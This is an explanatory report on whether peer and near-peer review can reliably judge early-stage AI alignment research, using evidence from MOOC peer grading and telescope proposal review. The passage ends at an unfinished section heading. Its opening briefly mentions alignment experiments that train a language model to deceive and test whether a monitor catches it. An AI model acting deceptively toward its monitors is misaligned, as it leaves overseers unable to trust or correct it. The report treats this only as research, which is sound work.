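# Can Peer Assessment Reliably Judge Early-Stage AI Alignment Research?

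## What it means to judge early alignment research reliably

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Much of it is experimental. A researcher might deliberately train a language model to deceive, then test whether a monitoring method catches it. Other work is mathematical, and some researchers take up more philosophical questions, such as what it would take for people to trust a system that understands its own workings better than they do.

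Newcomers enter the field by several routes. Fellowships such as MATS pair them with an established researcher for a few months and reject most applicants. Hackathons give small teams a weekend or so to try an idea and write it up. Other people post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites that carry much of the field's informal discussion. They all produce early-stage work, which may be a proposal (what to study and why), a research plan (methods, order of steps, and what would count as failure), or first results, often from one experiment on one or two models. Judges can check first results for mistakes, but for a proposal they have to forecast whether the idea will work, whether it would matter if it did, and whether this author can carry it out.

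Experienced researchers can't read all of this, so one remedy is peer assessment, in which people of roughly the same standing as the author judge the work. A variant uses near-peers, who are slightly more experienced, such as a programme's recent graduates. The number of judges then grows with the amount of work, but people who are still learning what good research looks like may not recognise it.

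### Why there is no answer key

Reviewers of alignment research mostly lack both the answer key that someone marking an algebra test has and the next-day feedback that a weather forecaster gets. Suppose a fellow proposes a method for detecting whether a model conceals its aims. The method's value depends on whether it would work on a later, more capable system, which may behave quite differently from anything available for testing now. Reviewers will find out years after the fellowship ends, if at all. Even then, success would be hard to see, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves little evidence about which research prevented it.

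In an essay about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how easy they are to evaluate. In some domains evaluation is nearly automatic because a number either goes up or doesn't. Empirical alignment research is harder to evaluate, but he thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. Conceptual research is the hardest because people can test it only by thinking about it, which he considers a weak test. He adds that the field is young, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, and that people disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

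The obvious way to test novice judges is to compare them with experts, but this comparison is less reliable if the experts disagree among themselves. Later citations are another common measure of a paper's quality. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a study in which authors' rankings of their own papers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. But citations take time to accumulate, and they measure attention as much as quality.

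A lot of novice work is empirical, and a careful reader can already find its ordinary faults, such as a missing control condition, test data that leaked into training, or a claim much wider than the experiment. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) separates soundness from importance in its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. Reviewers ask whether clear and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would want to know the findings. A paper that passes both tests should be accepted even if its significance is modest. Alignment research has a partial ground truth for soundness but not for importance. A proposal has no findings yet, so reviewers have little to judge except its importance and promise.

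### More submissions than readers

Computational linguistics and machine learning, the academic fields closest to most empirical alignment work, have public figures on how fast submissions are growing. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs a shared reviewing service for its conferences, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), whose editors published their counts in June in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). In the table below, area chairs are the senior people who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers.

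| ACL reviewing cycle | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

Some cycles are busier than others, so this four-month growth rate probably overstates the trend. Still, the editors had to relax the requirements for reviewers and assign extra reviews to authors who submitted several papers, and they conceded that quality might suffer. They described the problem as too many good-faith, properly formatted papers and did not attribute the surge mainly to junk.

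TMLR takes submissions all year round. It received about 150 a month, up from about 100 in the two years before, while its pool of reviewers shrank slightly, from 2,098 to 2,026, according to Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog, reports that the journal was receiving 500 submissions every 19 days, up from 500 every 60 days or so, which is an increase from 250 a month to roughly 790. Lawford also reports that submissions tripled within a year, and quotes the editors on people who submitted four to six papers within a week or two. The preprint repository arXiv, which hosts papers before or without formal review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable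 Access, and AI*.

The common cause is that AI tools have made manuscripts much easier to write, while the expert time available to evaluate them has not grown to match. Jessica points out that noisy reviewing makes this worse, because the more random the verdicts, the stronger the incentive to submit sloppy work. As a hypothetical example, if a weak paper has a 15% chance of getting through any one review, an author who submits five such papers has a 56% chance of getting at least one accepted.

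*ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports that 38% of May submissions, or about 6,500 papers, came from authors with no available publication record. According to the policy, most authors in the group that supplied no reviewer had submitted only one paper, so the organisers felt unable to allow every newcomer one submission without a reviewer. Since October, authors have had to supply a qualified reviewer or area chair for each paper, and papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

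A scheme in which novices sort novices' work has to beat the lottery, which picks good papers no better than chance but treats all papers in the draw equally and takes almost no resources to run. There is something to gain from beating it, because the organisers of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, found that many papers without any author qualified to review were excellent, although such papers were accepted much less often than others.

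Informal alignment work has the same shortage, but it is less visible because nobody formally rejects a forum post. According to the plan for a new Alignment journal, whose managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, workshops filter poorly for quality; preprints and forum posts come out fast, and a few attract deep scrutiny, but the feedback is "extremely uneven and illegible", and expert review rarely reaches any but the most popular pieces. Newcomers with no following are therefore the least likely to hear what is wrong with their work.

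Paying experts to fill the gap would be expensive. The journal's team considers about $3,000 per paper reasonable pay for reviewers, and spent roughly $850 per paper in a trial for a 2025 conference's proceedings. At those rates, reviewing a hundred novice projects would cost between $85,000 and $300,000, assuming enough experts agreed to do it.

### Agreeing and being right

*Reliability* is how far independent judges of the same work agree. *Validity* is how far their judgements track the quality one cares about, as measured by some better standard. Judgements can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose five reviewers compare two hackathon reports. One is clearly written, with attractive charts, and announces a detector that spots lying by a language model with 98% accuracy. The other is a clumsy write-up of a detector that failed. All five reviewers prefer the first report, but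 they are wrong. None of them opens the data, where every lying example happens to contain the word "secretly", so the detector has learned to spot that word rather than lying. The failed project had removed such giveaways and honestly reported how its detector performed without them.

Polish misled the reviewers because it is a *cheap signal*, a feature that is easy to see and agree on whether or not it reflects quality. *Bias* is error that always leans the same way, such as towards fluent English, a famous mentor, or a fashionable topic. Random error helps a project as often as it hurts one. *Manipulability* is how far someone can shift the outcome without improving the work. Authors can do this by adding polish, and judges can do it by *strategic reporting*, which means giving a judgement they don't hold because it benefits them. For example, a fellow might mark down another who wants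 the same place.

*Triage* is a quick first sorting that decides which work gets expert attention. From January 2027, TMLR plans to require some authors to take an automated interview about their paper before it can go to full review (*Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research*, 2026). One motive was an experiment in which Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief, invited authors to discuss ten submissions. TMLR reports that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. All ten submissions were already heading for rejection, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general, but it does suggest that fluent text is no longer good evidence that an author understands it.

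Mistakes in triage have unequal consequences. If a weak project gets through, an expert spends an hour or two on it and notices the mistake. Good projects that are rejected are lost, and the organisers won't learn how often this happens unless someone rechecks a sample of the rejects.

### Two formulas

Studies of judges report their results in different units, and a little arithmetic makes them comparable. The *correlation* r between two judges is 1 when their scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when one judge's scores carry no information about the other's. *Pairwise agreement* P is how often two judges put the same two pieces of work in the same order, with 50% being chance. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the two are linked by

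P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is that each judge's ordering of a pair depends only on the sign of the difference between two scores. The two judges' differences also correlate at r, and the formula gives the probability that two such quantities share a sign. A correlation of 0.2 means 56% agreement, 0.5 means 67%, and 0.8 means 80%. So a percentage that sounds only a little better than a coin toss can be a real if weak signal, and one that sounds respectable can hide a lot of disagreement. Real scores on a five-point scale produce ties, which the formula ignores, so it is an approximation.

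The other formula, which statisticians call Spearman–Brown, gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each judge's score can be split into a part that all judges share and noise specific to that judge. If scores are scaled to have a total variance of 1 and r is the correlation between two judges' scores, the shared part has variance r and the noise has variance 1 − r. Averaging the scores of k judges reduces the noise variance to (1 − r)/k and leaves the shared part unchanged. Reliability is the shared part's fraction of the remaining variance, r / (r + (1 − r)/k). If judges correlate at only 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71. Two separate panels of three would then order two projects the same way 64% of the time, and two panels of ten would do so 75% of the time.

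Both results depend on the batch of projects as well as the judges. If the shared part and the noise have equal variance, r is 0.5. If removing the obviously bad projects then halves the shared variance, r falls to 0.33, even though the judges are no worse. Agreement measured on a mixed batch will therefore overstate how reliably the same judges can choose among the decent projects.

More important, reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because averaging their scores removes noise but not the biases they share. Suppose half the variance in the shared part of their scores reflects quality and the other half reflects polish, with the two unrelated. The average score of a panel of three would then correlate with true quality at 0.46, and that of a panel of ten at 0.60. Adding more reviewers would bring the panel's reliability close to 1, but the correlation with true quality could not exceed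 0.71.

Two other measures are common. A *rank correlation* compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good project above a randomly chosen weak one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Noise in the experts' ratings also limits how closely any judge can match them. If a panel of experts has a reliability of 0.43, even a judge who perceived the experts' shared view perfectly would correlate with the panel's average at only √0.43, or about 0.65. A novice who reaches 0.5 against such a panel is doing considerably better than that correlation would normally indicate, at least at predicting what experts think.

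## Students grading students: Coursera's course on human–computer interaction

In 2012, Stanford professor Scott Klemmer taught a free online course through Coursera on human–computer interaction (HCI), the design of software and devices around the people who use them. Students designed a website, in assignments that ran from sketching what users need to testing a prototype on real people. Over the course's first two runs, 5,876 students submitted at least one assignment. The staff couldn't read all that work, and a computer couldn't mark anything so open-ended, so the students graded each other.

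### How the grading worked

*Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) describes how students graded each other. Every assignment came with a rubric, a grid that lists the criteria and the work needed for each score. On the last assignment, for example, one photograph of an interesting moment in the user tests earned 1 point, two earned 3, and three or more earned 5.

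After each deadline, staff graded about a dozen submissions, and eight of these served as practice for students. Students graded one at a time, seeing the staff grade and an explanation after each. They moved on once their grade was close to the staff grade, or after five attempts.

Each student then graded five randomly chosen submissions without seeing the authors' names. Staff had secretly graded one of the five, so the organisers could compare every grader with an expert with little extra work. At least four classmates graded each submission, and the student who wrote it received the median (the middle value) of their grades. Students who skipped the grading lost 20% of their own mark. On a typical assignment, three quarters of the gradings took less than about 13 minutes.

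The checks covered 99 submissions, and a typical one received 160 student grades. Kulkarni and colleagues repeatedly drew five of those grades at random, took the median and compared it with the staff grade. Peer and staff grades correlated at 0.73, which implies, by the arcsine formula, that about 76% of pairs of submissions would be ranked in the same order by both. In the first run, 57% of the simulated grades fell within 10% of the staff grade. In the second run, after staff had rewritten the rubrics, 65.5% did.

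Adding graders helped less and less:

| Peer graders per submission | Within 5% of the staff grade | Within 10% of the staff grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 57.2% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 60.4% |
| 11 | 40.9% | 64.1% |
| 101 | not reported | about 68.5% |

If the students' errors had been independent noise around the staff grade, combining 101 students' grades would have removed nearly all of it. Part of the remaining gap comes from inconsistent staff grading. When three staff members graded each of 50 submissions in a later run, all three landed within 10% of the submission's grade only 42% of the time. The rest of the gap presumably comes from errors that the students share, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not separate the two sources.

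Better wording probably explains much of the improvement between runs. Staff replaced words such as "trivial" and "shoddy", which students on campus understood from context, and split up questions that asked two things. Grading error fell from 12.4% to 9.9%, although the two runs had different students. The evidence that feedback helps is firmer because it comes from a controlled experiment with 756 students. Some saw a note saying whether their previous check grade was too high, too low or about right. Their next grades were off by 6.8%, compared with 7.7% for students who saw no note.

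### Estimating each grader's bias

In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (massive open online courses), Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) tried to get more accurate scores from the same grades by estimating which graders were strict, generous or careless. They had 63,199 peer grades from the two runs, and they developed their models on the first run and kept the second for testing.

The basic model treats every grade as a sum of three parts:

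grade = true score of the submission + grader's bias + random error

A grader's bias is how many points too high or too low they grade on average. The random error averages zero, and its spread is smaller for more reliable graders. The model also assumes, as priors, that biases average zero across graders and that true scores follow a bell curve around a typical score.

Nobody observes the true scores or the biases, and estimating either requires the other. The way out is to guess and refine:

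1. Take each submission's average grade as a first guess at its true score.
2. Compare each grader's marks with those scores to estimate the grader's bias and spread.
3. Subtract the biases from the grades and average again, giving more weight to reliable graders.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Piech and colleagues mostly used a random-sampling version, which also gives a measure of confidence in each score. The two versions produced nearly identical results.

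The priors matter because each student graded so few assignments. Suppose a student's five grades average 9 points above the estimated true scores. Some of that gap may be chance. If random errors are typically about 10 points and biases about 7, the model attributes only about 6 of the 9 points to bias and subtracts those.

To test the models, Piech and colleagues hid the grades of one staff-checked submission, estimated every grader's bias from the remaining data, then computed a score from four of the hidden grades. In the first run of the course, the typical error (root mean square) fell by a third, from 7.95 points with the plain median to 5.30 with the best model. In the second run it fell from 6.43 to 4.73, which Piech and colleagues report as a 31% cut, though those figures give 26%. Correcting for bias alone produced about 95% of the improvement. Estimating each grader's reliability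 added almost nothing, because four or five grades from each grader are too few to distinguish carelessness from chance.

Piech and colleagues measured these errors against the average grade from all the students who had graded a submission, not against the staff grade, although staff had graded these submissions too. They treated the student average as the true grade because they attributed most disagreements between students and staff to ambiguous rubrics. Their result therefore shows that four corrected grades can approximate the average of more than a hundred students' grades. That average still differed from the staff grade by more than 10% on nearly a third of submissions.

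The baseline is a plain median, whereas even the simplest model averages the grades and pulls extreme scores towards the typical one. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with bias.

### When the models failed

*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) tried similar models on a compulsory computer science course at the University of Hamburg. The 219 students worked in groups on 19 exercises, and about six students graded each submission using a sample solution. Teaching assistants also graded every submission, so here the comparison was with expert grades. None of the models beat the simple average of the peer grades.

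The researchers ruled out the obvious explanations. Each student had graded about 57 submissions, far more than on Coursera. On artificial data, the models needed only four grades per submission to be as accurate as the plain average of nine, and they kept most of this advantage when the data violated their assumptions.

Hamburg's graders had little consistent bias to correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, few students habitually graded more than 0.1 too high or too low, while more than half had random errors with a standard deviation of at least 0.14. If biases have a standard deviation of 0.05, which fits that description, and random errors one of 0.14, the average of six grades has a typical error of 0.061. Removing every bias reduces it to 0.057, an improvement of about 6%. In the HCI course's first run, by contrast, the bias-only model removed more than half of the squared error.

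Students also made mistakes that a model of strictness can't describe. Some submissions that earned zero from a teaching assistant got moderate or high marks from peers, typically because many graders had missed the same error. A statistical model can't distinguish this from a correct answer that everyone recognised. Students who earned better marks gave lower grades on average, apparently because they found more flaws, so correcting their grades for strictness could cancel out their skill.

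Sajjadi and colleagues also asked students to rank five submissions on some exercises instead of scoring them, which other researchers had recommended as more reliable. The results were rather bad, and many students admitted they had made less effort because ranking quickly felt easier. The researchers suggest that peer grading might work better where grading depends on taste rather than understanding. That fits the HCI result, but judging alignment proposals takes both.

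### The wider evidence

The HCI course's correlation of 0.73 is slightly above average. A 2000 meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch, which pooled the results of 48 earlier studies, found an average correlation of 0.69 between peers' and teachers' marks. A 2017 meta-analysis of schools by Sanchez and colleagues found 0.68, and *Peer assessment in the digital age* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) found 0.63 in studies since 1999. At those averages, peers and teachers order 72% to 74% of pairs the same way. The correlation ranged from about 0.33 to 0.86 depending on the circumstances, which corresponds to 61% to 83% of pairs.

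Li and colleagues found higher correlations in graduate courses, for individual rather than group work, and when organisers matched graders to authors at random. Correlations were also higher when grading was voluntary, and when graders wrote comments as well as scores or helped to draw up the criteria. They were lower in medical and clinical subjects, and in computer-assisted and anonymous schemes. The anonymity result is odd given the evidence on friendship below. All of these comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. For example, courses where grading is voluntary may have keener students.

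Falchikov and Goldfinch found that peers' marks agreed most closely with teachers' marks when peers gave one overall judgement against criteria they understood well, and less closely when they marked several dimensions separately.

The correlation between students' and teachers' grades also depends on how reliably the teachers grade. *Changes in the reliability and validity of peer assessment* (Zhang, Schunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that instructors' ratings of the same writing often correlate at only about 0.3, which limits even a perfect judge's correlation with a single instructor to about 0.55.

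Their own study includes a clear case of graders who agreed with each other but were wrong. Students of English at a Chinese university graded each other's essays, with four graders per essay. First-years agreed with one another about wording and sentence skills roughly as well as teachers did, but their grades for these skills had almost no relation to the teachers' grades; they were all missing the same errors. Their judgements were fairly valid on larger matters, such as whether an essay supported its main point. Fourth-years did much better on their language-level criterion, but that criterion was citation style, which has simpler rules than English usage.

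### Which way the errors lean

Most peer graders are generous. In *Beyond the Code* (2026), a study of an introductory programming course where students build games, peers' scores averaged 8.3% above the instructor's and correlated with them at 0.50 to 0.55. Peers and the instructor agreed more on what a player can see, such as the main character, than on code structure and documentation. Peers also overscored code structure the most. An alignment project is similarly divided between the write-up and the experiment's code, and any leak of test data would be in the code.

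Inflating every score by the same amount doesn't change a ranking, but giving high marks regardless of quality makes it useless. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 between peers' and teachers' scores for 19 master's presentations, where peers gave high marks whatever the performance. With so few presentations, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.74 to 0.02, so the true correlation may not be negative, but it is very unlikely to be strongly positive.

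HCI students graded work from their own country 3.6% higher than work from elsewhere, although they never saw names. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that graders may have better understood designs for their own surroundings, or guessed where the author was from and favoured their own country. Either could happen with research agendas, since reviewers can often tell which school of thought or mentor a proposal comes from. The effect of friendship is harder to measure, but *Impact of Social Relationships on Peer Assessment in E-Learning* (2024) reviews studies in which friends overscored each other, partly because students feared losing friends over a poor grade.

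Good students are somewhat better graders. In the data of Piech and colleagues, students with higher marks graded more reliably, although the very best were a little less accurate than the merely good. The best students graded the worst submissions too harshly, and the weakest students graded the best submissions too generously. In Hamburg the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.28 between a student's exam result and the size of their grading errors. Choosing reviewers by testing their own ability would therefore help only a little.

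HCI students who rushed were also erratic and slightly generous graders, while the most consistent graders took about 20 minutes. The best and worst submissions were the easiest to grade, and the hardest were those somewhat below average. This is a problem for triage if the cut-off falls in that range.

### Peers against AI graders

*Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (Impey, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) compared peer grades with grades from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. An instructor graded 120 short answers from three Coursera astronomy courses without seeing the other grades. GPT-4 had the instructor's model answers and rubric.

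| Course | Peers' average excess over the instructor | GPT-4's average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory astronomy | 7 points out of 100 | 1 point |
| Astrobiology | 9 points | 2 points |
| History and philosophy of astronomy | 22 points | 8 points |

Peers and GPT-4 both did worst on the history and philosophy course, whose questions were the most open-ended. When GPT-4 had no rubric, its grades were statistically indistinguishable from the peers'. Peers gave full marks to one long, rambling and largely wrong answer, and GPT-4 graded it much higher than the instructor did. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but the peers' mistakes are more likely to recur.

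Impey and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of their astronomy course, in which instructors were the most reliable graders, followed by trained undergraduates and then peers. This mildly supports using near-peers as graders, at least after training.

### What early alignment work lacks

The HCI course had no single right answer, but staff grades defined success, and the Hamburg exercises had sample solutions. Early alignment work has neither kind of standard. Experts can establish that a control condition is missing, so a programme could train and check novices on such faults much as Coursera did. But experts disagree about whether a proposal matters, and there are no outcomes yet to check their judgments against, so calibrating novices against three experts would teach them those experts' opinions. That may still be useful for triage, since the same experts would read the proposals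 that pass.

Rubrics transfer unevenly for the same reason. Checking whether a report describes a control condition is about as easy as counting photographs. Judging whether a method would still work on a more capable model is much harder, and clearer wording can't supply the knowledge graders are missing. The Hamburg failures are the more worrying precedent here, because those students passed wrong answers even when they had the solution.

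Two more features of the course probably make peer grading look more reliable than it would be for alignment research. All the students do the same assignment, so a grader who has read five submissions knows what a typical one looks like, while five alignment projects may be on five different topics. Online courses also admit everyone, so the work ranges from very poor to excellent. If a selective fellowship had half the spread in true quality (measured as variance), a correlation of 0.63 would fall to about 0.46, assuming that peers and teachers make equally large, independent errors. Pairwise agreement would drop from 72% to 65%.

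Grader-correction models would also have less data. A fellow who reviews three or four projects once provides too little to estimate their bias well, though near-peers who review for several cohorts might provide enough. Organisers would gain more from random assignment, hidden check projects and feedback to graders, all of which require few resources. Where no reference grade exists, they would need another way to reward careful graders, such as peer prediction.

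*Scaling Peer Assessments* (Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian engineering internship that used no reference marks. An instructor approved two interns, who helped approve others. After that, anyone who could explain a problem to an approved peer gained the right to approve others on it. There were no numerical scores and no routine second check. Of the 238 interns who answered a survey, 29% admitted to at least one lapse: less effort, a validator with a lower bar than the staff's, or a forbidden swap of approvals. 89% thought that at least a few approvals had gone through without proper examination. These are impressions from a minority of the 583 interns who took part, so they can't establish how many approvals were wrong. The organisers also couldn't check whether standards slipped with each step away from the instructor, because they had kept no record of who approved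 whom.

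## Researchers reviewing researchers: ALMA telescope proposals and NeurIPS papers

Astronomers who want time on a large telescope submit a proposal explaining what they would observe and why. Requests often total five to ten times more nights than are available. Reviewers have to forecast which observations will matter, and they have no answer key, so the task is closer to judging a plan for alignment research than to grading a student's website. Small panels of established astronomers used to review the proposals. Several observatories have now passed some or all of the reviewing to the applicants, and one of them, ALMA in Chile, has enough data to compare the two systems.

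### Making every applicant a judge

The idea came from an overloaded reviewer. Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, had three weeks to assess 113 proposals for the European Southern Observatory (ESO) on top of his teaching and research. At 20 minutes each that is a full working week, before any meetings, and he doubted that anyone could hold the first proposal and the last to the same standard. He teamed up with Donald Saari, who studies the mathematics of voting. The scheme that Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed in *Telescope time without tears* is now called *distributed peer review*, a system in which everyone who submits a proposal must review some of the others. It works like this:

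1. The observatory sends each applicant m proposals from other people in the same subfield.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order that they expect astronomers in general would choose, even if their own preference differs.
3. Anyone who misses the deadline forfeits their own proposal.
4. The observatory merges the short lists into one long list by a Borda count. The last proposal on a reviewer's list gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to m − 1 for the first. A proposal's points from all its reviewers decide its place.
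5. The observatory compares each applicant's short list with the merged one. If they match well, the applicant's own proposal moves up a few places, and if they match badly it moves down.

The number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals, so each reviewer's load stays the same. People who submit more proposals have to review more, which discourages them from submitting many in the hope that one is accepted by chance.

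Merrifield and Saari suggested scoring the match with

Q = 1 − D / (m²/2)

where D adds up, over the m proposals, how many places apart each one stands in the two lists (m²/2 is rounded down if m is odd). Identical lists give Q = 1 and exactly reversed lists give Q = 0. As an example, they suggested rewarding applicants above 0.6 and penalising those below 0.3. But a reviewer who shuffled ten proposals at random would score about 0.34 on average, so most people who did this would escape the penalty.

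They tested the scheme on 100 imaginary proposals with a known true order. Each simulated reviewer could correctly order proposals more than ten places apart but couldn't distinguish closer ones. With eight proposals per reviewer, the errors in the merged list were about as small as this ten-place limit. The scheme also coped when 10% of reviewers ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their lists, especially after the organisers removed the reviewers whose rankings matched the merged list worst. However, the competent reviewers were unrealistically consistent. Two of them would put about 90% of pairs in the same order, far more than real astronomers do.

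### ALMA's rules

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory, receives about 1,700 proposals a year. By 2019 it needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, who travelled to meet in person. In most years, each reviewer had read about a hundred proposals. ALMA switched to distributed review for smaller requests in 2021, and for everything but its largest programmes in 2022.

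Each team names one member as its reviewer. That person ranks ten proposals from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), with no ties, and writes comments on each. Reviewers work alone and don't see who wrote the proposals. In an optional second stage, they read one another's comments and can revise their rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of the ranks. ALMA then combines the ten ranks each proposal received.

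If the reviews don't arrive, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal, however good it is. This threat works. In the first full round, reviewers completed 1,492 of 1,497 sets on time, and ALMA rejected one proposal for missing reviews, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022). Applicants without a PhD could review if they named a mentor who had one.

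ALMA did not adopt the bonus for matching the consensus. Donovan Meyer and colleagues point out that it could penalize reviewers for honest disagreement, but concede that anonymous reviewers have no particular incentive to review well. Applicants competing for the same telescope time may even gain by marking rivals down.

### How much ALMA's reviewers agree

ALMA's records from 2011 to 2025 cover more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews, split about equally between panels and applicants. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) examines every case in which two reviewers read the same two proposals, and reports how often they ranked the proposals in the same order. Applicants agreed 56% to 57% of the time. Panel members agreed equally often before they met, so the panel experts were no more consistent than the applicants who replaced them.

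Two reviewers who order 56% to 57% of pairs the same way have a correlation of about 0.2, by the arcsine formula. That is weak, but ALMA collects ten rankings for each proposal, and two separate groups of ten such reviewers would order about 75% of pairs the same way. If scores follow a bell curve, the two groups would share only a little over half of their top 15%, which is roughly the share of proposals that ALMA accepts with high priority.

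Reviewers often disagreed about the same proposal. About 26% of proposals were ranked best by one reviewer and worst by another. If all ten reviewers had ranked at random, this would have happened to 41%, so the rankings contain some signal. Still, applicants who receive such mixed verdicts may find them hard to interpret. Carpenter and Corvillón converted the old panels' scores into rankings of ten to see how those reviewers would have done under the new rules. The typical spread of ranks was 2.59 places for panel members, based on the scores they gave before meeting, and 2.63 for applicants acting as reviewers.

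Reviewers disagreed least about the weakest proposals, somewhat more about the best, and most about those in the middle. Graders on the Coursera design course had the same difficulty with middling work.

Students did about as well as anyone else. Carpenter and Corvillón sorted reviewers by career stage and compared every combination. Agreement ranged only from 55.7% to 56.9%, and was lowest between students and the most senior astronomers. This is good evidence that near-peers can stand in for senior researchers as individual judges. However, the students were already on research teams applying for telescope time, so they had more experience than many people who enter an alignment hackathon.

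After panel members talked, their pairwise agreement rose to between 63% and 71%, even though the panels had by then dropped roughly the weakest 30% of proposals, leaving those that were harder to separate. In the simulated rankings, 17% of proposals still received both the best and the worst rank, down from 30% of the same proposals before the meeting. But people who have heard the same arguments will naturally agree more, and a different panel might have heard different arguments. Carpenter and Corvillón cite studies from other fields in which separate panels, each in reasonable internal agreement, judged the same applications quite differently. Without independent information about which proposals were better, it is hard to tell whether discussion made the panels more accurate or only increased their agreement.

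### Comments, regions and reputations

In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate other reviewers' comments on proposals they had also read, without seeing the rank that went with each comment or the commenter's career stage. They rated 54% of comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. Ratings barely depended on the commenter's career stage or claimed knowledge of the topic. Only 228 people took part, about a fifth of those eligible, and they were more diligent reviewers than the rest.

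Even if only 10% of reviews are bad, about 65% of applicants will receive at least one, assuming each gets ten reviews and the bad ones fall at random. Under the old system, a panel chair could stop a careless comment before it went out. To do the same now, ALMA would have to check about 16,000 comments a year.

Applicants from Europe and North America ranked above average both before and after the switch to distributed review, and those from Chile and elsewhere outside ALMA's main partner regions ranked below average. East Asian applicants also ranked below average, but their rankings began to improve in 2022, the second year of distributed review. Reviewing ten proposals a year may have taught applicants what a competitive proposal looks like, though that should also have helped Chilean applicants, whose rankings didn't improve in the same way. Men and women ranked about equally under both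 systems.

Experience also mattered under both systems, with first-time applicants doing worst. Astronomers who had applied every year did better than average under the panels but lost much of this advantage under distributed review. Their advantage began to shrink in 2019, when ALMA started shuffling the names on each proposal so that reviewers couldn't tell who led it. Panels were still reviewing the proposals then, so the advantage probably shrank because reviewers could no longer recognise and reward a familiar name.

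ALMA's change was not an experiment, so the study can't isolate the effect of changing the judges. ALMA hid applicants' names entirely in the same year that it introduced distributed review, and it later changed how it matched proposals to reviewers. Astronomers' interests and ALMA's advice about how much time to request also shifted. Differences between regions could reflect bias, differences in the quality of proposals, or both. Most importantly, Carpenter and Corvillón did not check whether highly ranked proposals led to better science. This would be difficult to check, because proposals that don't get telescope time usually produce no results to compare.

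### Trials at ESO and Gemini

ESO ran a more direct comparison in 2018, in which applicants and the usual committee judged the same proposals. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, in which 172 volunteers each reviewed eight proposals. Their rankings didn't affect who got telescope time.

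Kerzendorf and colleagues first compared the volunteers with each other. They repeatedly drew two groups of three reviewers for each proposal, and found that about 40% of the proposals in one group's top quarter were also in the other's. Chance would give 25%. The ESO committee's own members had agreed to about the same extent before their meetings, so the researchers concluded that distributed review was statistically the same as a traditional panel. But this only shows that the volunteers disagreed with each other about as much as committee members did, and it is a separate matter whether both picked the same proposals:

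| Overlap between the volunteers' ranking and the committee's | Top quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the committee met | 37% | 37% |
| After the committee met | 26% | 44% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

Before the meeting, the overlap was lower than the roughly 51% that the researchers' simulations predicted, but chance could explain the difference. After the meeting, the two rankings hardly overlapped except among the weakest proposals. Only 136 proposals reached the meeting, so each quarter contained 34 and the percentages are noisy. The meeting clearly moved the committee's ranking away from the volunteers', but nobody knows whether it led the committee to favour better proposals.

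Of the volunteers asked about proposals outside their expertise, 62% said they had struggled or might have been unfair. Applicants rarely rated graduate students' comments "very helpful", but only about a dozen reviewers had no PhD, and ALMA's much larger surveys found no such gap between students and other reviewers.

*The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (Mason, Côté and colleagues, 2014) describes a much smaller trial of the method in 2014. Nine applicants agreed to rank each other's proposals, and eight did so. Their three lowest-ranked proposals were also the committee's three lowest of the nine, and the committee ranked their top two third and fourth. Nine proposals are too few to establish much, but Gemini went on to use distributed review for a programme whose monthly deadlines made committee meetings impractical. Six of the seven volunteers who gave feedback opposed marking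 down reviewers who disagreed with the group, partly because this might penalise beginners.

### Two committees for the same paper

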